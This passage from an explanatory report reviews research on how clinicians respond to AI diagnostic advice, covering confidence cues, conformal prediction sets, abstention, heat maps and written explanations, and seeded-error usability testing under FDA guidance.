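According to the trial's registration, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the light's colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, ratings of 95%, 75% and 70% would average 80% and turn the light red. Only two of the three raters were independent of the model giving the advice, because GPT-5.1 was rating advice from ChatGPT-5.1.

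Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in graded the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016), so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. For comparison, planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in the same team's earlier trial.

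The trial can't show which cue worked, because every physician in the treatment group got both. The accuracy statement might have made physicians more careful with every case, or the traffic light might have directed them to the bad recommendations. A trial would need four groups to separate these effects: no cue, each cue alone, and both. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, because stating overall accuracy barely helped in the income study, but participants in that study were doing a very different task.

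The errors in the study may also have been easier for the light to flag than those in a clinic would be. The researchers planted them, so a language model rating the advice had a fair chance of noticing that something didn't fit. If ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own, GPT-5.1 might well repeat it as a rater, and the other two models could share it. A hospital that wants to copy the design should first check how often the light turns red on the adviser's real errors.

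### Asking physicians to judge the advice themselves

It would be easier to ask physicians to consider how reliable the advice is, without giving them any new information. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this with 20 physicians at a Japanese university hospital. Each physician worked through 20 cases, with three minutes per case to read a medical history and a list of ten possible diagnoses, both produced by AI Monshin, a system that questions patients in the waiting room. The list contained the right diagnosis in half of the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list.

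Those ten diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the other ten. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and a study this small could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

The physicians' judgements of the list suggest why the question didn't help. When the right diagnosis was on the list, they said so 87% of the time, but when it was missing, they noticed only 36% of the time. They mostly tended to accept the list. It is hard for physicians to notice that a diagnosis is missing if they don't already know it, and the question didn't help them tell a good list from a bad one.

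The question may even have increased their trust. Afterwards, the physicians who had answered it typically estimated the system's accuracy at 72.5%, and the others at 45%, though this difference could also be chance. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest telling physicians the system's accuracy in advance, or asking something more specific, such as which findings don't fit the diagnoses. The more specific question seems better, because physicians can look for findings that don't fit.

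### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction is a method that replaces a single answer with a set of answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. The hospital chooses the coverage it wants, say 90%, and collects n past cases with known diagnoses. The software then does the following:

1. For each past case, it computes a misfit score, s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
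2. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.
3. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis whose misfit score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 past cases, the cut-off is the 90th score. If that score is 0.8, the set includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. For a patient with probabilities of 55% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure and 15% for a blood clot in the lung, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains that higher coverage requires larger sets. A set that lists every possible diagnosis always includes the correct one but gives a physician no information.

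A set can help a physician choose the next step. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) applied the method to cancer classification and found that the set contained the right label for 79.7% of the samples the model misclassified. For one breast cancer sample, the set left the level of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, uncertain, so the physician would know to order a further test.

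Conformal prediction at the 95% level guarantees only that 95% of sets will contain the right answer across many patients. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* overstates this in an example where the set contains diseases B and D, saying that the patient has one of them with 95% probability. Coverage of 93% on fixed X-rays and 60% on portable ones could satisfy a guarantee of 90% overall. A set can also contain only a wrong diagnosis, and this error is especially convincing because the set appears to rule out everything else.

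One remedy is to compute a separate cut-off for portable images, but this requires enough portable images. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that clinicians may rely on too few cases because the usual guarantee holds for any number of cases. That guarantee is an average over all the samples a hospital might have drawn. With 19 past cases and a target of 90%, about one hospital in 20 would have true coverage below 77%. With 999 cases, about one in 20 would have coverage below 88%.

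Certifying a limit on rare, severe errors takes even more data. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested a version of the method that targets such errors on three kinds of medical image. The method could certify an overall limit of 5% for two of them, but could not certify a limit of 1% for any. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1%, a hospital needs about 300 severe cases without a single error, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. It needs more cases if it tests several claims at once.

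The guarantee also holds only if new patients resemble the old ones, so a new scanner or a change in admissions can break it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that there is still no clear account of how prediction sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

### Withholding an answer

A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Developers can change this by setting an uncertainty limit above which the software gives no answer and leaves the case to a person.

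Verboom and colleagues tested this approach in 2025 on 41,469 past mammography examinations of 15,522 women in the Dutch screening programme. In the method described in the ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading*, the AI decided alone whether to recall a woman for further tests if it was confident, and otherwise two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. Radiologists would have had to read 61.9% of the examinations, with cancer detection and recall rates similar to those of standard double reading, according to *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*.

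Healthcare in Europe identifies the measure of uncertainty as the entropy of the average probability of cancer in the most suspicious region. For a probability p, entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The entropy is 1 when p, the AI's probability of cancer, is 50% and about 0.14 when p is 2%, so a cancer given a p of 2% counts as a confident negative. *Healthcare in Europe* shows the one cancer, found by radiologists at screening, that the AI would have missed in this way. It is reassuring that there was only one, but such an error is harder to catch than wrong advice because no radiologist would look at the image.

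Operators also need to be able to tell a withheld answer from a normal result. If the X-ray system simply leaves a portable image unmarked, a physician may assume that it found nothing. The screen should be explicit:

> NO RESULT. The system cannot assess this image reliably. Read it as if there were no system.

### When a check pays

Operators usually respond to a sign of doubt by checking that output more carefully. A check is worth making if

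chance of error × chance the check finds it × harm avoided > cost of checking.

A hospital needs a common unit to compare the harm from errors with the time spent on checking. Suppose a second look at an X-ray takes five minutes and finds half of the system's errors, and the hospital values avoiding a typical error as much as an hour of staff time.

| Type of image | Chance of error | Value of a check | Cost | Worth checking? |
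|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 40% | 0.40 × 0.5 × 60 = 12 minutes | 5 minutes | Yes |
| Fixed machine | 6.7% | 0.067 × 0.5 × 60 = 2 minutes | 5 minutes | No |
| Average of all images | 10% | 0.10 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes | 5 minutes | No |

A hospital that knew only the average error rate would check nothing, and would miss the chance to correct about 20 errors in every 100 portable images. Whether checking is worthwhile also depends heavily on how much harm an error does. If an error were worse than losing 150 minutes of staff time, as a missed pneumonia in a frail patient surely is, even images from fixed machines would be worth checking.

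The chance that a check finds the error is the easiest part to overestimate. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, a 2023 study of a severe lung condition, the AI was unsure about 20.8% of chest X-rays. Physicians were right on 69.8% of those and the AI on 59.6%, so having physicians read them instead would give about 10 more correct answers per 100. Sometimes a clinician's check adds nothing. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that when wrong AI advice misled endoscopists, they had often been unsure themselves, and the AI had struggled with many of the same cases. When a case is hard for both the clinician and the AI, a flag should prompt a test or a call to a specialist.

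The benefit of these warnings also depends on how common the disease is. Fang and colleagues estimated what would happen if radiologists corrected the errors in scans where the other models disagreed with the detector. When 30% of patients had a bleed, reviewing flagged negative results improved accuracy by 3.4%, with false flags on 1.1% of cases. When only 5% had one, accuracy improved by 0.41% and false flags rose to 1.4%. The same warning could therefore be worthwhile in an emergency department but a nuisance in an outpatient clinic.

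This rule handles confident errors worst, because a high score makes the chance of error look too small to justify a check. The hospital should estimate that chance from its own records by counting how often high-scoring or green-lit outputs were wrong. This requires someone to keep checking a random sample of them. If a radiologist reviews 50 green-lit X-rays a month and finds five errors, about a tenth of green-lit outputs are wrong, and the hospital should change the light's threshold or remove the light.

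## Explaining the reasons behind a recommendation

A physician who knows that a recommendation has a 40% chance of being wrong still can't see what might be wrong with it. Many systems therefore also display reasons, such as the test results that raised a risk score or the part of an X-ray that led to a diagnosis. Developers call this explainable AI and hope that clinicians who see a bad reason will reject the advice, but in experiments clinicians have done so much less often than one might expect.

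### Four kinds of explanation

The simplest explanation is a list of the inputs that influenced a score most. SHAP, a common method for making these lists, adds a patient's values to the model one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. The change depends on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order. Suppose a typical patient's predicted risk of sepsis is 5%. For one patient, temperature alone would raise it to 10%, blood pressure alone to 15%, and the two together to 30%. Temperature adds 5 percentage points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 10. Blood pressure gets the other 15 points of the increase.

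| Order | Temperature adds | Blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 5 points | 20 points |
| Blood pressure first | 15 points | 10 points |
| Average | 10 points | 15 points |

The averages add up to 25 percentage points, the full rise from 5% to 30%. They describe the model's arithmetic and aren't evidence about the cause of the illness. A patient whose blood pressure was low because of dehydration would get the same list.

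A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, starts from the coarse grid of visual features that a neural network computes near the end of its processing. It calculates how much each feature raises the score for the diagnosis, adds up these effects in each square of the grid, and lays the result over the image as a blurry patch of colour.

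To explain a result with similar cases, the software turns each image or record into a list of numbers and finds the earlier cases whose numbers are closest to the new case's. The physician sees those cases beside the new one, usually with their confirmed diagnoses.

A language model can explain its own diagnosis, often step by step, though the explanation may not accurately describe the calculation that produced the answer. Developers can also use a language model to turn a separate risk model's results into a short note, but the language model may add mistakes that the risk model didn't make.

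| Explanation | Errors it could expose | Errors it can't expose |
|---|---|---|
| Influential inputs | A mistyped or outdated value, or a shortcut such as an antibiotic order | A sign that isn't among the inputs, such as new confusion |
| Heat map | A diagnosis based on the wrong part of the image | A wrong reading of the right part, or an overlooked tumour, which stays as uncoloured as healthy tissue |
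| Similar cases | A patient unlike any earlier one, or close matches with conflicting diagnoses | A difference that the software's measure of similarity leaves out |
| Written reasons | An invented finding, or a step that doesn't follow | A relevant fact that the text never mentions |

An explanation may also cover only part of how a system reached its answer. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists reviewed a system that judged how far a cancer had spread. One kind of explanation let them check individual lesions but not the logic the system used to determine the cancer stage from those lesions.

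Misses are the hardest errors to expose, partly because nobody looks for an explanation when the system gives no warning. At the invented Hillside Hospital, the sepsis score often misses patients on drugs that suppress the immune system. A list of inputs might show that a normal temperature had lowered such a patient's score, and a nurse who knew that these drugs can hide a fever would see the problem immediately. But without a warning, the nurse has little reason to open the list.

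### A pneumonia model that relied on age

In a study published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heat maps would help clinicians catch a very obvious error. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed real cases of respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes in each patient.

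AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the study included hospitals in 13 US states. Each case came with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged two cases alone and then six with ratings from an AI model. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas that had influenced the model.

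Some of the ratings came from a model the researchers had trained to be reasonably accurate, and others from models they had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

| AI model | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
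| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Heat maps recovered 2.2 of those points, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Even if this benefit was real, about four fifths of the loss in accuracy remained.

According to Jabbour, a clinician has to understand what a heat map is meant to convey as well as what it shows. Here, participants had to know that the coloured patch marked the model's evidence, notice that it lay over bone, and conclude that the rating was worthless. Two thirds of them didn't know that patient demographics could systematically bias an AI model. An editorial published with the study warned that time pressure on a real ward would probably make the problem worse.

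The experiment leaves open whether a different explanation would have worked. A sentence such as "This rating depends mainly on the patient's age" would have required much less interpretation than a patch of colour on the ribs. But someone would have had to discover the bias before writing that sentence, and a hospital that knew about the bias should have switched the model off.

### Boxes, example images and heat maps

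The form of an explanation can change how physicians use the same advice. In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system, which was right about six and wrong about two. Some physicians saw boxes marking the areas behind the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, which the system had supposedly matched to the patient's. Expert radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation.

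| | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes clearly worked better than examples when the advice was right. When it was wrong, physicians got only about a quarter of the cases right with either explanation, and the small difference between the two could be due to chance. Boxes also made physicians agree with the advice more quickly, and this effect was almost equally strong for right and wrong advice. Physicians didn't rate boxes as significantly more useful than examples, so they may not have noticed the effect.

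These results come mostly from junior physicians, since three quarters of the participants were residents. Every physician also saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, separated the effect of a heat map from that of the diagnosis. They gave 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones three examinations each of the arm or hand to interpret. Participants first judged each image without AI feedback, then saw it with a heat map, and finally learned whether the AI had found an abnormality and how confident it was. The AI had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

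| Examinations | Accuracy before AI | Accuracy after heat map | Accuracy after AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
| No abnormality | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |

The heat maps didn't help even when the AI was right. They significantly lowered accuracy on examinations with an abnormality, and accuracy recovered only after participants learned the diagnosis. One likely reason is that a coloured patch by itself could mark either a fracture or the area that led the AI to classify the bone as normal.

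Students were more easily influenced than qualified radiographers. They said they had changed their minds after 23.5% of heat maps, compared with 14.3% for the radiographers. After the AI's diagnosis, the figures were 32.7% and 19.3%. Overall accuracy was low, perhaps because people took part on their own devices, including phones. The heat map always came before the diagnosis, so the study didn't test how useful it would be alongside the diagnosis.

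Other studies have found more benefit from explanations. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw explanations had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's output. Both groups detected 90.4% of disease, so the explanations apparently helped radiologists clear healthy patients. This is useful, but a hospital worried about missed tumours would need a different remedy.

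The extra benefit can also be very small. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map brought it to 88.5%, which wasn't a significant further improvement.

### Written reasons

A written reason is easier to understand than a heat map, but it can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 111 medical students. One group received no explanations, another received correct ones and the third received misleading ones.

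According to EndoAI (2026), each group had 37 students who had finished their foundational courses but hadn't started their main clinical rotations. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The explanations were similar in length and format. The misleading ones often used true premises to support a false conclusion, which made them hard to dismiss by checking individual facts.

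Students without explanations answered 21% of the questions correctly, and students with correct explanations answered 23%, which wasn't a significant improvement. Sketchy, a medical-education company, reports that misleading explanations cut accuracy to less than half of the 21% achieved without explanations. Students given misleading explanations were about as confident as those given correct ones.

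These scores are very low. Guessing would give 20% if each question had five options. The students apparently knew too little to benefit from a good explanation or reject a bad one, so the trial is more relevant to clinicians working far outside their field than to specialists.

A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* supports this distinction. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that when a language model gave laypeople explanations, their diagnostic accuracy rose by about 13% if the AI was right and fell by about 21% if it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave convincing reasons for bad advice, and more experienced clinicians were more resistant. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu points out that the people with the most to gain from AI are often the most easily misled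 by it.

Clinicians can also trust a system too much. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each assessed 80 images, with written explanations, heat maps, both or neither. Written explanations made them rely too much on the AI, but text combined with a heat map was the most useful format, possibly because the map lets a reader check which part of the image a written claim comes from. When the AI was right but its explanation contained a lot of incorrect information, participants performed worse.

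The best result for written reasons comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a scan and a short description. A control group worked alone, and three other groups received advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in different formats.

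| Format of the advice | AI's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over control group | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

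Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column gives this little support, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasons as with almost no explanation. Step-by-step reasons may have helped mainly by making the model more accurate, or by making radiologists more willing to follow its correct diagnoses.

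The researchers' own checks gave mixed results. Step-by-step reasons still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The advantage was not significant when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, though this excluded cases where the advice could have made the most difference.

The list of five diagnoses did surprisingly badly. Radiologists usually followed its first choice when that choice was wrong, even though listing alternatives should discourage a physician from settling on one diagnosis too early. Some of the gap between formats may reflect harder cases, since the wrong answers in each format came from partly different cases. Still, a list of alternatives may not be enough to make readers consider them.

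### Why explanations persuade more than they warn

An explanation can raise average accuracy even if it makes errors harder to catch. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, studied 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students, who had a financial incentive to be right. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, the average effect in percentage points is

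gain = 4.3 × a − 4.6 × (1 − a).

The overall effect of explanations is positive whenever the AI is right more than about 52% of the time. If the AI is right 80% of the time, explanations would add 2.5 points overall. A manufacturer could truthfully report that improvement even though the explanations had made clinicians worse at dealing with the system's errors.

One possible reason for this pattern is that clinicians may sometimes ignore explanations, which could be part of what happened with the biased pneumonia model. They don't always ignore them, since explanations changed the students' accuracy and made physicians agree faster when an X-ray had boxes on it.

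More likely, people respond to the presence of a reason without judging its quality very well. The boxes sped up agreement with right and wrong advice by nearly the same amount. Spitzer and colleagues found that the correctness of GPT-4's explanation had only a limited effect on whether radiologists followed the diagnosis. If clinicians were using the reasons to check the advice, the quality of the reasons should have mattered much more.

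The explanations also contribute to the problem, because a system can usually produce a plausible reason for a wrong answer. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and a physician finds the reasons plausible for 76 of the 80 right recommendations and 17 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Plausible reason | Implausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | 76 | 4 |
| Recommendation wrong | 17 | 3 |

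Of the 93 recommendations with plausible reasons, 76 are right, so a plausible reason should raise the physician's confidence only from 80% to 82%. An implausible reason should lower it to 57%, which is low enough to justify checking the recommendation. Implausible reasons should therefore affect the physician's confidence more than plausible ones do. A physician who becomes much more confident after reading a plausible reason is making a mistake, even though the recommendation is usually right.

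The table also shows that even physicians who checked every recommendation with an implausible reason would catch at most 3 of the 20 errors. To catch more, they would need the system to give reasons that look noticeably worse when it is wrong. Better training might help them notice flaws they now overlook, but it can't reveal flaws that aren't in the explanation.

Agreement between a clinician and an AI can also be falsely reassuring. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* examined cases where clinicians and an AI had reached the same diagnosis. Clinicians trusted the AI slightly more when its reasons overlapped with their own, though the correlation was very weak (0.087). But if a harmless feature of a mole misleads both the clinician and the AI, the matching reason will seem like confirmation.

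Studies of trust can overlook these problems. A 2024 review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of seven medical-imaging studies. Higher trust is an improvement only if the AI is reliable enough to justify it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it tested only correct advice, so any increase in agreement with the AI looked like an improvement.

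The broadest summary of the evidence is *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, the 2026 review cited earlier on certainty scores. It covers 45 studies chosen from 5,850 articles. The review concludes that explanations can increase trust but may also make clinicians trust incorrect recommendations too much. This fits Khanna and colleagues' results better than Jabbour's, in which heat maps had little effect, good or bad. The review also found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI support, though not consistently.

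### When clinicians notice a bad reason

The case for showing reasons is strongest for systems whose reasons clinicians can compare with the patient's record. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one such system, AICare, with 16 physicians, nurses and students at three Chinese hospital sites. Some estimated the one-year risk of death for patients with kidney failure, and others estimated the risk of preterm birth in multiple pregnancies. Each participant assessed five patients using AICare and five using an ordinary summary of the record.

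AICare displays a curve of the patient's risk over time and a ranked list of the inputs behind the latest prediction. Clicking an input adds its history to the curve. A language model also writes a short note based on the results. The researchers told participants that the system could be wrong and deliberately included patients whose predictions were incorrect.

Several participants noticed reasons that made no sense to them. A chief physician saw that the note mentioned a digestive disease although its value in the record was zero. "When the conclusion contradicts clinical common sense, the doctor cannot trust it," she said. Another chief physician objected to the weight given to cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, and a senior nurse suspected that the model overemphasised uric acid. An obstetrician questioned how the system had filled in missing values.

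Unexpected reasons could also be useful. One physician, who usually focused on albumin and potassium, said that the system's emphasis on sodium and parathyroid hormone had "opened up my thinking", and she wanted to look into the literature on them. That seems a sensible response to a surprising but medically possible reason.

These clinicians probably had an easier task than those who saw heat maps from the biased pneumonia model. A kidney specialist knows what uric acid is and can look up its value, whereas few physicians have learned to interpret a coloured patch produced by a neural network. But a correct prediction can come with an implausible reason, so a clinician who notices such a reason hasn't necessarily caught a wrong prediction.

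The results on accuracy are less encouraging. Zhu and colleagues could compare it for only eight participants, all from one kidney department.

| Participants | Correct without AICare | Correct with AICare |
|---|---|---|
| 5 senior | 14 of 25 decisions | 20 of 25 decisions |
| 3 junior | 11 of 15 decisions | 9 of 15 decisions |
| All | 25 of 40 decisions | 29 of 40 decisions |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but average confidence across all 16 participants rose significantly, from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5. The participants also found the work less mentally demanding. A clinician who feels more certain without being more accurate may be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

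Senior clinicians seem to have checked the system more actively. In the screen recordings, they inspected individual points on the risk curve an average of 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 times for junior clinicians. The comparison is tentative because the recordings covered nine senior clinicians and only three junior ones, but it fits the finding in *Nature Medicine* that experience protects clinicians against convincing reasons for bad advice.

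Explanations may also lower clinicians' confidence when the AI is wrong. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians used an AI to recognise genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI was wrong, their confidence fell by an average of 0.154 with an explanation and 0.056 without one. When it was right, their confidence rose more with an explanation. A good explanation should have both effects, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish that these explanations did.

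### Reasons for review and accountability

Even if reasons don't improve a physician's decision, the physician may need them later. Zhu and colleagues cite the argument that opaque systems turn clinicians into "liability sinks", who take the blame for errors they could neither understand nor prevent. On this view, physicians need access to the basis of the advice when they have to justify a treatment to a patient or a court. The FDA's criterion of independent review rests on a similar idea.

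Reasons are worth recording whether or not a busy clinician can spot a bad one, because someone investigating errors can compare many explanations at once. A physician who sees a single heat map with colour over the ribs may think little of it, but a safety officer who compares 50 from the biased pneumonia model would be much more likely to notice that the colour repeatedly falls outside the lungs.

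An explanation can help investigators only if the record is accurate. A hospital should store the input values, the output, the software version and the explanation as the clinician saw it. If a language model writes the reasons, the hospital also needs to keep the results it was summarising, because a persuasive paragraph that doesn't reflect the original calculation could easily mislead an investigator.

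Displaying an explanation can also shift blame unfairly to the clinician. After an error, a manufacturer might argue that the heat map was on the screen and the physician should have noticed the problem. In Jabbour's experiment, hundreds of clinicians saw heat maps, which barely helped. A displayed explanation is therefore poor evidence that a clinician could reasonably have caught the error.

### Displaying reasons that clinicians can check

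The need for a record doesn't require a paragraph of argument beside every recommendation. It is probably safer to show a few facts that the clinician can verify, and keep the full explanation one click away. Zhu and colleagues recommend linking each statement in a language model's note to the data behind it. At Hillside Hospital, a sepsis warning might look like this:

> POSSIBLE SEPSIS. Examine the patient.
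>
> Main reasons: pulse 128 (10 minutes ago), blood pressure 92/54 (10 minutes ago), high white cell count (yesterday, 06:10).
>
> Not used by this score: medicines, recent surgery, confusion.

The times let a nurse see that the blood count is old. A list of influential inputs can't include a sign that the calculation never used, and the last line covers that gap. If the patient had an operation this morning, the nurse knows that the score didn't take it into account. Nobody has tested this display, and people who see it every day may soon stop noticing a line that never changes.

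A hospital can test whether clinicians use the reasons by showing them some wrong ones in a simulation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a suitable method, in which researchers kept the AI's recommended insulin dose but shuffled the reasons, so that the listed contributions belonged to the wrong inputs. Experts made sure that the shuffled reasons weren't accidentally plausible, and the physicians didn't know about the change. If clinicians accept a recommendation just as readily with shuffled reasons as with real ones, they aren't using the reasons to check it.

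## Testing whether operators catch the errors

Operators may still accept wrong advice even when the label, training session and alert wording all look good. To find out whether these measures work, someone has to show operators wrong output and record what they do with it. Medical device manufacturers already test their products on users in a similar way, and their procedure is a good starting point.

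### From risk analysis to the final test

The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes the usual procedure. The manufacturer first lists the tasks that users perform and asks what would happen if they did each one wrongly or not at all. A task is critical if either failure could cause serious harm. The FDA recommends judging tasks by the severity of the harm instead of its probability, because it is very hard to predict how often people will make a particular mistake.

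For a decision-support system, much of this list comes from the error profile. At the invented Hillside Hospital, it might include these tasks:

| Output of the sepsis score | Critical task | Possible harm if the operator fails |
|---|---|---|
| No warning for a septic patient on drugs that suppress the immune system | Suspect sepsis from the patient's condition | Late treatment, possibly death |
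| False warning six hours after surgery | Examine the patient before starting treatment | Unnecessary antibiotics, while internal bleeding goes unnoticed |
| Correct warning for a patient who looks well | Examine the patient anyway | Late treatment |
| Low score before the first blood count is back | Disregard the score | False reassurance |

The next step is to run small, early tests, which the FDA calls formative evaluation. These can be informal. For example, a designer might show a few nurses a paper mock-up of the screen and ask them to think aloud. If one of them reads "no result" and says that the patient must be fine, the designer has quickly found a serious problem while it is still cheap to fix. The manufacturer's employees can take part in these tests, but they may know the product too well or be reluctant to criticise it.

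The final test uses the finished product in a realistic simulation that covers every critical task. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so if nurses and physicians use warnings differently, the test should include at least 15 of each. Participants should get the same training as real users, then a break of an hour to several days, because people forget. The label should be available if it would be in real use, but nobody should tell participants to read it. Participants shouldn't think aloud, because people don't do that at work.

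If participants make serious errors and the manufacturer responds with a better label or more training, the FDA wants test results showing that the change works. It considers labels and training less effective than design changes because they rely on people remembering or looking something up. A manufacturer should therefore check whether it could remove an error before testing an explanation of it.

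The equivalent international standard is IEC 62366-1, which the Johner Institute, a consultancy, lists among the recognised standards for this work. In the United States, some manufacturers may no longer have to submit results from a final test. Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that guidance from May 2026 lets a manufacturer argue that these results are unnecessary, based on the interface's history of use, its complexity and the existing safeguards. Lenz expects reviewers to ask for the results in many cases anyway, and a hospital can also ask for them before it buys a system.

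### Seeding errors and recording two answers

An ordinary device test looks for mistakes such as pressing the wrong key. A test of advice also has to show what the operator would have decided without it, since a nurse who misses sepsis after the score stays silent might have missed it anyway. A seeded-error test, in which some of the output is wrong on purpose, can separate the two:

1. Choose past patients whose correct diagnosis is known. For some of them the system's output should be wrong, with both misses and false alarms. The system's own past errors are best, because invented ones may be easier to notice.
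2. Let the operator read the case without the system and record a first answer.
3. Show the system's output exactly as it would appear on the ward.
4. Record the final answer, along with anything the operator opened or checked.
5. Keep the correct answers back until the end. Feedback after each case would turn the test into a training session.

Suppose 20 nurses and physicians at Hillside each judge whether 20 patients have sepsis, which gives 400 pairs of answers. The score is right for 12 patients and wrong for the other 8.

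| First answer | Score | Number | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 168 | 165 | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 72 | 45 | 27 |
| Right | Wrong | 110 | 88 | 22 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 | 6 | 44 |

Two rates matter most. One is the share of right answers that operators abandoned for wrong advice:

abandoned right answers = 22 / 110 = 20%.

The other is the share of wrong answers that they kept against right advice:

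kept wrong answers = 27 / 72 = 37.5%.

A high rate of accepting wrong advice indicates automation bias, and a high rate of rejecting correct advice indicates under-reliance. Overall accuracy rose from 69.5% to 76%, but wrong advice overturned one right answer in five, which the accuracy figure alone doesn't show.

These rates still don't show whether the explanation worked. For that, the hospital needs a comparison group that gets the same cases without the explanation, with chance deciding who goes into which group. The results might look like this:

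| What the group received | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40% | 36% |
| General disclaimer | 24% | 55% |
| Label naming the failing cases | 20% | 37.5% |

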